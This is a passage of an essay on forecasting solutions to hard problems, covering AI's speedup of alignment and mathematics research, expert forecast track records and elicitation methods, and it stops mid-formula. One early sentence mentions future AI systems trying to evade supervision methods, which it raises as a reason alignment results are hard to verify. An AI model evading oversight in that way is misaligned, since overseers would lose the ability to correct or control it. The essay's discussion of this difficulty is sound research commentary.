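The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast partly because of mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

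This reasoning works best for the parts of alignment that resemble mathematics. Jin and colleagues mention a test called First Proof, in which AI produced acceptable solutions to seven of ten unpublished research problems. A lemma that an alignment theorist needs this year may resemble those problems more than a famous conjecture does. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested also did well on alignment problems that already had benchmarks.

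Most alignment results have no equivalent of a proof checker, however. No program can certify that a supervision method will work on a future system that is trying to evade it. Leech and colleagues noted in October that even for OpenAI's computer-checked proofs, someone had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Weak checking limits the value of producing more ideas. Suppose AI proposes 100 solutions to an alignment problem and five of them work. Reviewers recognize 90% of the good ones but also accept 20% of the bad ones. On average, they will accept 4.5 good solutions and 19 bad ones, so an accepted solution has only a 19% chance of working. Ten times as many proposals would mean ten times as many to review, and the chance would still be 19%. A proof checker that almost never accepts a wrong proof avoids this problem.

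The part of research that AI doesn't speed up also limits the overall gain. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With Anthropic's figure of 26%, the overall speedup can't exceed 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, even if AI does its share of the work instantly. If half the work is human checking and AI makes the other half ten times faster, the speedup is 1.8. The real gain could be larger if people move to work AI still does badly, or smaller if some of AI's share is extra tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. Neither company's figure is specific to alignment research.

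Some researchers expect full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Patel in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. An alignment forecast for the 2030s depends heavily on whether Patel or Erdil is more accurate.

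### A rule for adjusting

A forecaster who adjusts a historical rate should state the multiplier, give the evidence for it, and publish the forecast both with and without it. If the historical rate is k and the multiplier is m, the chance of a solution within t years is

1 − e^(−m × k × t)

The table applies this to an imaginary alignment problem with a historical rate of 2% a year.

| Multiplier | Evidence for it | Chance within ten years |
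|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: research continues at its historical pace | 18% |
| 1.35 | AI does 26% of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before | 24% |
| 1.8 | AI does half the work ten times faster and people still check everything | 30% |
| 7 | Alignment speeds up as much as OpenAI's sweep suggests for mathematics | 75% |

Most of a 75% forecast comes from the comparison with mathematics. A reader who rejects that comparison can still accept the historical rate and use a different row. For problems whose solutions can't be reliably checked, the evidence so far supports a forecast closer to the middle rows than to the last one.

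The multiplier may also change over time. Suppose it is 1.35 until AI can do all the research, and 10 from then on. If full automation arrives at the end of 2030, which is close to Patel's view, the chance of a solution by the end of 2036 is 73%. If it arrives in 2040, Erdil's median date, the chance is 24%. Erdil's view implies a higher figure, because he allows for a much earlier date. If there is a 20% chance that full automation arrives at the end of 2028, and it otherwise doesn't arrive before 2037, the chance of a solution is 35%. The multiplier of 10 is an assumption in all three cases, and the forecaster should say so.

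A multiplier should adjust a rate only for changes the rate doesn't already include. The rate of 33% a year for the Millennium problems in 2026 already includes AI, so raising it again for AI would count the same change twice. The forecaster should also apply a multiplier for AI only to the stages that AI speeds up. Clay's rules, for example, require a two-year wait after publication, however quickly AI finds the proof. An alignment method may similarly need a year of use before anyone can measure how often it fails.

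## How experts' forecasts about hard problems have turned out

A forecaster who has adjusted a base rate will usually want to compare it with the dates that specialists give. How much to trust those dates depends on how earlier ones turned out, but the famous examples are a poor guide because people repeat them for being wrong. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine", nine years before the first nuclear reactor ran. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. If a thousand perfectly calibrated experts each make one prediction with 90% confidence, about a hundred will be wrong, and someone who reads only those will learn nothing about the other 900.

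Forecasts are better evidence when somebody collected them before the outcome and kept the successes along with the failures. The table ranks several kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many questions fixed in advance, with every answer scored | A forecasting tournament, clinical trials | Forecasts on related questions tend to fail together |
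| Past forecasts compared with later measurements | Energy costs | Few technologies, all from one period |
| All the answers to a poll about one problem | P versus NP | At most one outcome to check |
| A running forecast on one question | The Riemann hypothesis | Some of the entries may be out of date |
| Published predictions that somebody gathered later | Human-level AI | Nobody knows how many are missing |
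| A single remembered remark | Rutherford on atomic power | People remember the failures |

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann studied the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. His hypothesis was that, apart from a simple series of exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a number x, and the hypothesis implies that its error never grows much faster than √x. Below ten billion, for example, there are 455,052,511 primes. The formula's estimate is about 3,100 too high, which is small next to √x, or 100,000.

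Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, on November 20, 2026. Hardly anyone had expected it so soon. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), the central estimate on Metaculus a few days earlier was 2035, and Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before that. The Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The page for the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) also showed older forecasts, from November 2025, for related questions.

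| Date of the forecast | Source | Expected date of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 forecasters | December 2059 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | The 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | 2050 |
| A few days before the proof | Metaculus | 2035 |

The 2059 figure comes from a separate question with few participants, so some of the change may reflect who answered. Even so, forecasters moved the date much earlier within a year and were still off by nine years.

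A forecast can be reasonable even if its median misses by nine years. At a constant hazard rate, a median wait of nine years means a rate of about 7.7% a year, so forecasters who gave 2035 should have put the chance of a proof in the next twelve months at about one in fourteen. That is close to the AI-adjusted rate of 7% a year calculated earlier for mathematical problems. Forecasters who gave 2059 should have put the chance for the coming year at 2%. One early proof is weak evidence about anyone's method, but several would suggest that the forecast rates were too low.

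There was almost no sign of this proof until shortly before it arrived. In August, an unreleased Claude model made progress on a related question about primes, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* told readers that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Alpöge's timeline starts on October 6, with a result that OpenAI published that day, and ends on November 16. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for an analogous problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses functions that equal zero many times over at the same point, and Claude found a way to imitate this for whole numbers, which have no obvious equivalent.

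The general signs were stronger. AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and the October release included a paper on a weaker form of Riemann's hypothesis. A forecaster who noticed these could have raised their estimate for the following year to 15% or 20%, but would have had no reason to name November.

Some forecasts were much further off. Mowshowitz reproduces one by Claude, which gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus median implied about 0.8% for a window of that length. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might ask such a question because a proof already existed.

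A popular story about bad forecasts also involves the Riemann hypothesis. Carl Ludwig Siegel recalled a lecture from around 1920 in which David Hilbert ranked three problems by how soon he expected them to be solved. Hilbert hoped to live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, and thought the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He said that nobody present would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Rodion Kuzmin proved this in 1930, when Hilbert was still alive. Fermat's last theorem took until 1994 and the Riemann hypothesis until 2026, so Hilbert had the order exactly backward. But three problems have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would be exactly backward one time in six.

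### The market on P versus NP

The Riemann proof quickly changed expectations about other problems. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who reported that real-money prediction markets put the chance of resolving P versus NP before 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5% the week before.

On November 23, the same week as the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, explains that complexity theorists had considered it a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. A surprise in the other direction had come in October, when the two companies announced AI-generated disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which makes a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) describes the resulting alarm among people who feared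 that a fast algorithm would break the encryption that protects bank accounts.

Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction and says the price should already have been above 5%. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so the week's news justifies a move to 50% only if it was 19 times as likely in a world where somebody settles the problem before 2028 as in one where nobody does. If the price had started at 15%, a ratio of less than six would have been enough.

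The prices for different deadlines are also hard to reconcile. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified solution before the end of 2026, which was then 37 days away. If each later 37-day period had the same chance, the chance of a solution before 2028 would be about 85%. The 16% price is compatible with the prices for later deadlines only if traders thought there was a fair chance that a company already had a proof and would soon release it. Mowshowitz considers the 16% too high and the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low.

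Specialists in the field disagree with the market's new price. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Lance Fortnow argues that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. He knows of no good approach, and compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together on reaching the moon. A commenter replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months or days. Mathematicians eventually proved Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres with techniques that did not exist when he made it. Someone a few hundred years ago could have said that nobody would ever prove it, because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement.

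Fortnow's record on AI is a reason to give his forecast less weight. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, he recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. He did not imagine that AI would be finding the proofs within five years, and he says he has given up predicting what it will prove next. He still expects P versus NP to need techniques that AI won't invent alone. The results of October give this some support, since *Open No More* (2026), on the same blog, says they brought the problem no closer. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, also notes that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved despite enormous amounts of computing.

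### Three polls of complexity theorists

P versus NP has an unusually good record of expert opinion because Gasarch has polled researchers about it three times. *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002) reports the first set of answers, and Hemaspaandra and Gasarch published the third with a comparison of all three. The middle answers in the table are approximate because Gasarch grouped the dates by decade.

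| Poll | Respondents | Expected a resolution by 2100 | The same, leaving out people with no answer | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 62% | 78% | 2030s |
| 2012 | 152 | 53% | 56% | 2070s |
| 2019 | 124 | 66% | 66% | 2050s |

Gasarch was amazed that the share expecting a resolution by 2100 rose to 66% in 2019, when there had been little or no progress since 2012. Comparing this with the 62% from 2002 is misleading, because the 2002 total includes 21 people who gave no date. Of the 79 who did, 78% expected a resolution by 2100, so confidence was lower in 2019 than in 2002. The 2019 poll was also an online form with boxes to check, which Gasarch thinks made people feel obliged to choose an answer.

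Of those 79 people in 2002, five named a date before 2010 and twelve named one from 2010 to 2019, so at least 17 were wrong. The 17 included Juris Hartmanis, a founder of complexity theory, who chose 2012, and László Lovász, who chose 2017. Another 13 chose the 2020s, including the mathematician Béla Bollobás, who named 2020. He recalled that he and a colleague had once celebrated a solution over dinner before finding a fatal mistake in it.

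The poll's spread of answers was more sensible than many of the individual dates in it. If we treat the whole poll as a single forecast, 17 of 79 answers amount to a 22% chance of a resolution by the end of 2019. The historical rate of 1% a year gives 16% for the same 18 years. With chances this low, the lack of a resolution is only weak evidence that the experts as a group were too optimistic.

Jeff Hirst remembered saying in the mid-1980s that somebody would solve the problem by 1990 "for sure", but in 2002 he guessed 2100. Clyde Kruskal guessed 2036 in 2002 and repeated it in the third poll so that he would be wrong only once. Fortnow guessed 2050 in 2002, but called any guess meaningless because the answer might take five years or 500.

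Gasarch's forecasts for another problem were first too optimistic and later too pessimistic. The unique games conjecture, posed in 2002, concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch recalls expecting in 2006 that somebody would prove it by 2011. In 2016, he correctly expected a proof by 2026. In January 2026, he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI published a proof that October. Correcting his 2026 forecast for his optimism in 2006 would have made it less accurate.

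### A tournament with errors in both directions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides stronger evidence because its organizers fixed the questions in advance and scored everyone's answers. Its 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes are now known.

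Participants underestimated AI on all four of the benchmark questions. The next table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
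| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question alone, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% gets 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. These four outcomes all resulted from the same improvement in language models, so they aren't independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four.

A separate series of contests, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that scores on tests such as MATH were far above the middle of the predictions. Professional superforecasters made the largest errors. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

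In the 2022 tournament, the same people who underestimated progress in AI overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to be capturing 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and specialists expected 600,000 tons. The actual figure was about 10,000 tons.

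Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat two simple rules: assume no change, or extend the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Short-term questions about famous problems are similar. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by the Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa, asked about a solution before July 2025, and 73 forecasters gave it a 1% chance. They were right, but until September 2026 anyone who always answered No was also right.

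#### The falling cost of energy

Forecasts of energy costs have a longer record. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks experts' earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019, and against what simple models would have predicted using only the data available at the time. One model extends the past rate of cost decline over time. The other uses Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. With a 20% fall per doubling, three doublings cut the cost to 0.8³, or 51%, of its starting level.

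The models' forecasts were more accurate than the experts', but every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. One of the researchers warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covered one period and a set of related technologies. A better-than-expected decade for energy manufacturing could make many forecasts look pessimistic at once.

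*Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies that found many projections for solar panels and batteries still too pessimistic. Both are mass-produced, so forecasters can learn from a long record of falling costs. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air had no such record in 2022, so forecasters had to rely more on developers' plans. The tournament's forecasts of carbon capture would have been worse if forecasters had applied the reasonable lesson from solar power that experts underestimate clean energy.

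### Forecasts that came too early

Fusion power is the standard example of a technology that always seems a few decades away. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. No fusion power plant existed in 1975. In December 2022, a laboratory in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Whether that result counts as what Bhabha predicted depends on the resolution criterion.

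Some of these dates were missed for lack of money. A 1976 US government plan for fusion gave different dates for different budgets, with a demonstration reactor by about 1990 on the most generous budget and none at all on the smallest. Actual spending later fell below the smallest, so the missed 1990 date doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. But fusion projects have also fallen behind when they had funding. When governments agreed in 2006 to build the ITER reactor in France, they planned to start it in 2016. The schedule published in 2024 put the start of research in 2034, 28 years after the agreement instead of 10.

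#### Human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whether it came from the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like those whose dates had already passed without human-level AI being achieved.

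These predictions are weaker evidence because people are more likely to publish striking views. A researcher in 1970 who thought human-level AI was a century away had little reason to write an article saying so. AI Impacts later reanalyzed the collection and found that people working directly on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may have known more, but they may also have joined the field because they were optimistic. Past failures also don't show that current forecasts are too early. People have often wrongly predicted that AI was 20 years away, but in 2022 forecasters expected the olympiad result to take longer than it did.

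#### Clinical trials

The best evidence of optimism comes from medicine. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of newly registered trials to estimate the chances that the main result would be positive, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish on time. Outcomes were available for 104, 281 and 536 trials, respectively.

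| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Average Brier score | Base rate from other records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 48.3% |
| Full recruitment | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 54.0% |
| Finishing on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 27.3% |

The investigators predicted the main result no better on average than someone who always said 50%, and they did much worse on recruitment and timing. Only 17% of the people approached took part, so the exact figures may not apply to all investigators.

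Their judgment still contained some information. If one picks a trial with a positive result and one without, the leader of the positive trial gave the higher forecast 76% of the time. The correction that Kahneman and Tversky proposed can use this figure. It gives a correlation of roughly 2 × 0.76 − 1 = 0.52, so the forecaster should keep about half of the distance between the average guess and the base rate:

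48.3 + 0.52 × (59.6 − 48.3) = 54%

For finishing on time, the same comparison gave 55%, barely better than chance, so the correlation is only 0.1 and the corrected forecast is 32%. Both corrected forecasts are closer to the actual results than the originals, but they are still too high because the trials in the study did worse than the base rates from other records.

People judging other researchers' trials don't show the same consistent optimism. McGill's *How well can you predict the outcome of clinical trials?* (2018) reports that cancer experts who forecast the results of more than a dozen trials were not very accurate and, if anything, were too pessimistic. Success rates do not seem to differ enough to explain the difference in optimism. *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, by Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues, surveyed 137 oncologists about cancer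 trials, 40% of which succeeded, close to the 43% success rate of the investigators' own trials.

### Testing the explanations

Experts' ranges are often too narrow, but this can't explain why so many AI forecasts missed on the same side, because narrow ranges produce surprises in both directions. An ordinary miss is also easy to mistake for overconfidence. In November 2025, Metaculus users' median forecast for the next solution of a Millennium problem was September 2031, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to February 2036. The solution came in September 2026, outside that range, but half of all outcomes should fall outside a range of that kind.

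Armstrong and Sotala tested another theory, that people expect great discoveries shortly before the end of their own lives. They compared the predicted dates for AI with the predictors' life expectancies and found no such pattern. In the P versus NP polls, some people did mention their lifetimes. Benoit Razet hoped for an answer within 50 years so he could see it, and Fortnow now expects not to see one. Peter Shor offered a better explanation for many distant dates. He chose the 2050s because he thinks nobody can see more than 30 years ahead, so he meant only that he didn't expect a solution before then.

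Forecasters' stake in the outcome could explain the clinical trial results and the early dates given by people working on general AI. Specialists in other fields may have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate a danger. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts on nuclear weapons gain importance if more countries seem likely to acquire them. Yet when they scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years, these specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons. Specialists had no such advantage in predicting changes to national borders. A stake is therefore a reason to correct a specialist's forecast rather than discard it. It also can't explain the olympiad forecasts, since superforecasters had little at stake and were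 the furthest off.

The best explanation for the late forecasts is that people treated the available tools as fixed. Fortnow made this mistake in 2022, and it also appears in the Metaculus forecasts of November 2025, although those were consistent with one another. The median dates were 2052 for the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics of particle physics, 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and 2072 for P versus NP. At constant rates, these imply yearly chances of about 2.6%, 2.0% and 1.5%. If the other three open problems were similar, the chance of at least one solution was about 12% a year, or 50% over just under six years. That matches the separate forecast of 2031 for the next solution.

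But if problems are resolved independently at those rates, the chance that two or more are resolved in the same year is less than 1%. Two were resolved in 2026 because AI improved at mathematics in general. A forecaster who considers each problem separately will miss the chance of better tools, which raises the rate for all of them at once. A few respondents to the 2019 poll did consider that chance. Ryan Krusinga expected a resolution sooner than most people thought because of AI, and Oliver Friedman predicted that a neural network would discover an incomprehensible proof, which people would verify line by line.

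Häggström discusses the competing explanation that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people had thought. That could be true of any one problem, but it is less convincing for a year in which AI also made progress on hundreds of others, because all of them would have to have been easier than they looked.

Stale forecasts account for part of the error on Metaculus. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't update their predictions, so the real expectation just before the Riemann proof was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Staleness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tao's forecast of 2050 was only a month old. The effect is clearer on the question of when an AI working independently will solve a Millennium problem and publish the solution in a journal. The median was December 2033 in January 2025, from 14 forecasters. It was August 2035, from 18, after AI reached gold-medal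 standard at the olympiad that July, and was still as late as December 2035, from 17, in June 2026. With so few forecasters, one or two new ones can affect the median more than a year of scientific progress does.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe the mistake of giving nearly the same probability whatever the time span. Someone might put the chance of an event at 50% within 5 years and 60% within both 10 and 25. If the chance within 5 years is 50% and the rate stays constant, the chance is 75% within 10 years and 97% within 25. A forecaster may have good reasons to expect the rate to fall, but should be able to state them.

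### Corrections

Each of these errors calls for a different correction.

| Error | Correction |
|---|---|
| People overrate their own projects | Pull the forecast toward the base rate, and pull harder if the forecaster has been poor at telling successes from failures |
| The forecast assumes today's tools | Make separate forecasts for ordinary progress and for much better tools, then weight them |
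| The range is too narrow | Check how often the same people's past ranges contained the answer, and widen the new one to match |
| The forecast depends on a budget | Forecast the budget separately |
| Entries on a platform are old or few | Use only those made since the last major result, and give a small group less weight |
| The probability barely changes with the deadline | Calculate the yearly rate that each answer implies and compare them |

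When experts forecast poorly, it may help to ask them a different question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes research in which experts rated how complex a technology's design was and how much customization it needed, instead of forecasting its cost. Researchers then used past technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. Experts could judge a technology's features reliably, though they were poor at forecasting its price.

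A single rule for all expert forecasts would do worse than these specific corrections. Doubling every remaining wait, based on the fusion forecasts, would make ITER's planned start date more accurate by moving it from 2016 to 2026, but it would worsen the last Metaculus estimate for the Riemann hypothesis by moving it from 2035 to 2044. If the forecaster instead halved every wait, based on the Riemann forecasts, that estimate would improve to 2031 but ITER's date would worsen to 2011. Even a rule for one group of people would fail, because the same participants in the 2022 tournament were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about carbon capture.

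The possibility of better tools can make an early solution more likely and still leave a large chance that the problem stays open for decades. Suppose a problem's rate of solution has a 70% chance of staying at 1% a year and a 30% chance of rising to 20% from now on because of new tools. The chance of a solution within ten years is 33%, compared with 10% if the tools stay the same, but the chance that the problem is still open after thirty years is 52%. A forecaster who used a single constant rate that also gave 33% for ten years would put the thirty-year figure at only 31%, and would be far too confident of a solution within a generation.

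## Asking experts, markets and AI models for forecasts

William Gasarch asked complexity theorists for a date and published their answers. Elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities from people or models, can get more information from the same experts. The organizer chooses a panel, gives it base rates, asks for probabilities, lets members discuss their reasons, asks again, combines the answers and scores them once the outcomes are known. Choices at each step can change the result as much as a real disagreement about the science.

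### Choosing a panel and giving it base rates

Track records are a better guide than fame to who should be on a panel. The risk analyst Roger Cooke writes in the magazine *Resources* that good expert forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to study how to identify good forecasters. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, they describe growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate.

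The same seems to hold for specialists answering questions in their own fields. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies in which 530 experts assessed 580 quantities whose true values were known or became known later. Shuffling the answers among the members of each panel almost never produced a best member as good, or differences between members as large, as those in the real panel. If only luck separated good experts from bad ones, shuffling would have made little difference.

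Few alignment researchers have a forecasting record, and a question about 2045 will resolve too late to give them one. For such cases, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe other signs of skill, including how a person's forecasts compare with other people's and how the person behaves while forecasting.

Panelists also need a starting point for their estimates. One expert on quantum computing told surveyors that the chance of a breakthrough was hard to estimate because so few engineering projects had overcome comparable difficulties. The organizer can supply base rates, but any number panelists see may pull their answers toward it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) cites a case from 2023. When the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked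 for odds of "1 in X" and listed the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Both the format and the examples changed, so we can't tell which mattered more, or which answer was closer to what people believed.

As a precaution, the organizer can ask panelists for forecasts before and after showing them any base rates, then report how much the forecasts changed. Showing two or three reference classes with different base rates also makes one number less likely to dominate.

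### How the wording changes the answer

In fall 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The researchers' combined forecasts put the two events 69 years apart, even though they should happen at about the same time, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

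| Event and wording | Even odds by |
|---|---|
| Every task, both wordings combined | 2047 |
| Every task, naming a year for a given probability | 2040 |
| Every task, giving a probability for a given year | 2057 |
| Every occupation, both wordings combined | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. They may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although both groups were told to consider only what was feasible.

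The middle rows of the table show a second effect, which depends on whether the question fixes the years or the probabilities. Half of the respondents gave the probability that the event would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The median wait was 34 years with the first wording and 17 with the second. At a constant hazard rate, those medians imply an 18% and a 33% chance within ten years. Earlier surveys found a gap in the same direction. Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

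The researchers also expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem, but it took three. Careful question wording can only help show what experts believe, so it can't correct a mistaken belief they all share.

The method of combining answers also affects the forecast, but less than the wording does. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey of 289 researchers that used both wordings. Its main estimate for human-level AI was 2060, and other ways of combining the same answers gave somewhat different years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against reporting a single median year and suggests giving two points instead, such as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

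For an open problem, the organizer can ask each panelist for the chance of a solution by a given year and for the year when that chance will reach a given level. Someone who gives a 20% chance of a solution by 2035 but says the chance will reach 50% in 2033 has made a mistake, and can fix it before anyone uses the answers. The form should also let people answer "never", because someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the problem is insoluble has no median year for a solution.

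### Discussing and asking again

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Panelists answer separately and anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and panelists revise their answers, often over several rounds.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets panelists interact more. Each person looks into the question and makes a private estimate. The group then sees all the estimates and discusses them with a facilitator, who tries to find out where people interpreted the question differently or know different facts. Everyone makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with the group, and the facilitator combines these estimates mathematically.

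Discussion is useful partly because people misjudge how much they disagree. Individual forecasts of AI timing varied widely in the survey by Grace and colleagues, but only 10% of the respondents asked thought their view differed "a lot" from the typical researcher's.

Agreement after a discussion is not evidence of accuracy, because panelists may move toward the median only because it is the median. Suppose five panelists start at 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%, and each moves halfway toward the median for that reason. They end at 12.5%, 15%, 20%, 35% and 50%. The spread has halved around the same median, but nobody has learned anything about the problem. A coordinator can guard against this by asking everyone who changes an answer which fact or argument prompted the change.

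Asking the same people again months later shows how they respond to news. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, about AI's impact by 2040. Answers were on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, so a change in who answered can't explain the increases.

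### Combining the answers

Suppose one expert is 90% sure that somebody will solve a problem between 2030 and 2032, and another is 90% sure it will happen between 2050 and 2052. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2040 to 2042, a period in which both think a solution is very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and rather severe mistake. It is better to average, for each year, the two experts' probabilities that the problem has been solved by then. The combined forecast is about 50% by 2040, and its range runs from roughly 2030 to 2052, which reflects how much the experts disagree. This method also works for panelists who think the problem will never be solved.

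In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their best guesses was 533, but the median of their combined probability distributions was close to the true number, 200. Across the 49 studies, averaging best guesses typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as giving better experts more weight. Dividing an error by 1.65 reduces it by 39%, not the 65% that Cooke and colleagues report. Most of the improvement came from combining distributions, which doesn't require knowing who the better experts are.

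Adding experts to a panel may not make the average of their best guesses more reliable. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts make so many extreme errors that this average may never converge as the number of forecasts grows.

#### Weighting three experts

Cooke's classical model gives experts unequal weights based on their answers to test questions, often called seed questions, whose true answers only the analyst knows. For each question, an expert states three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the bins should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across the questions.

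Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. For N test questions,

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

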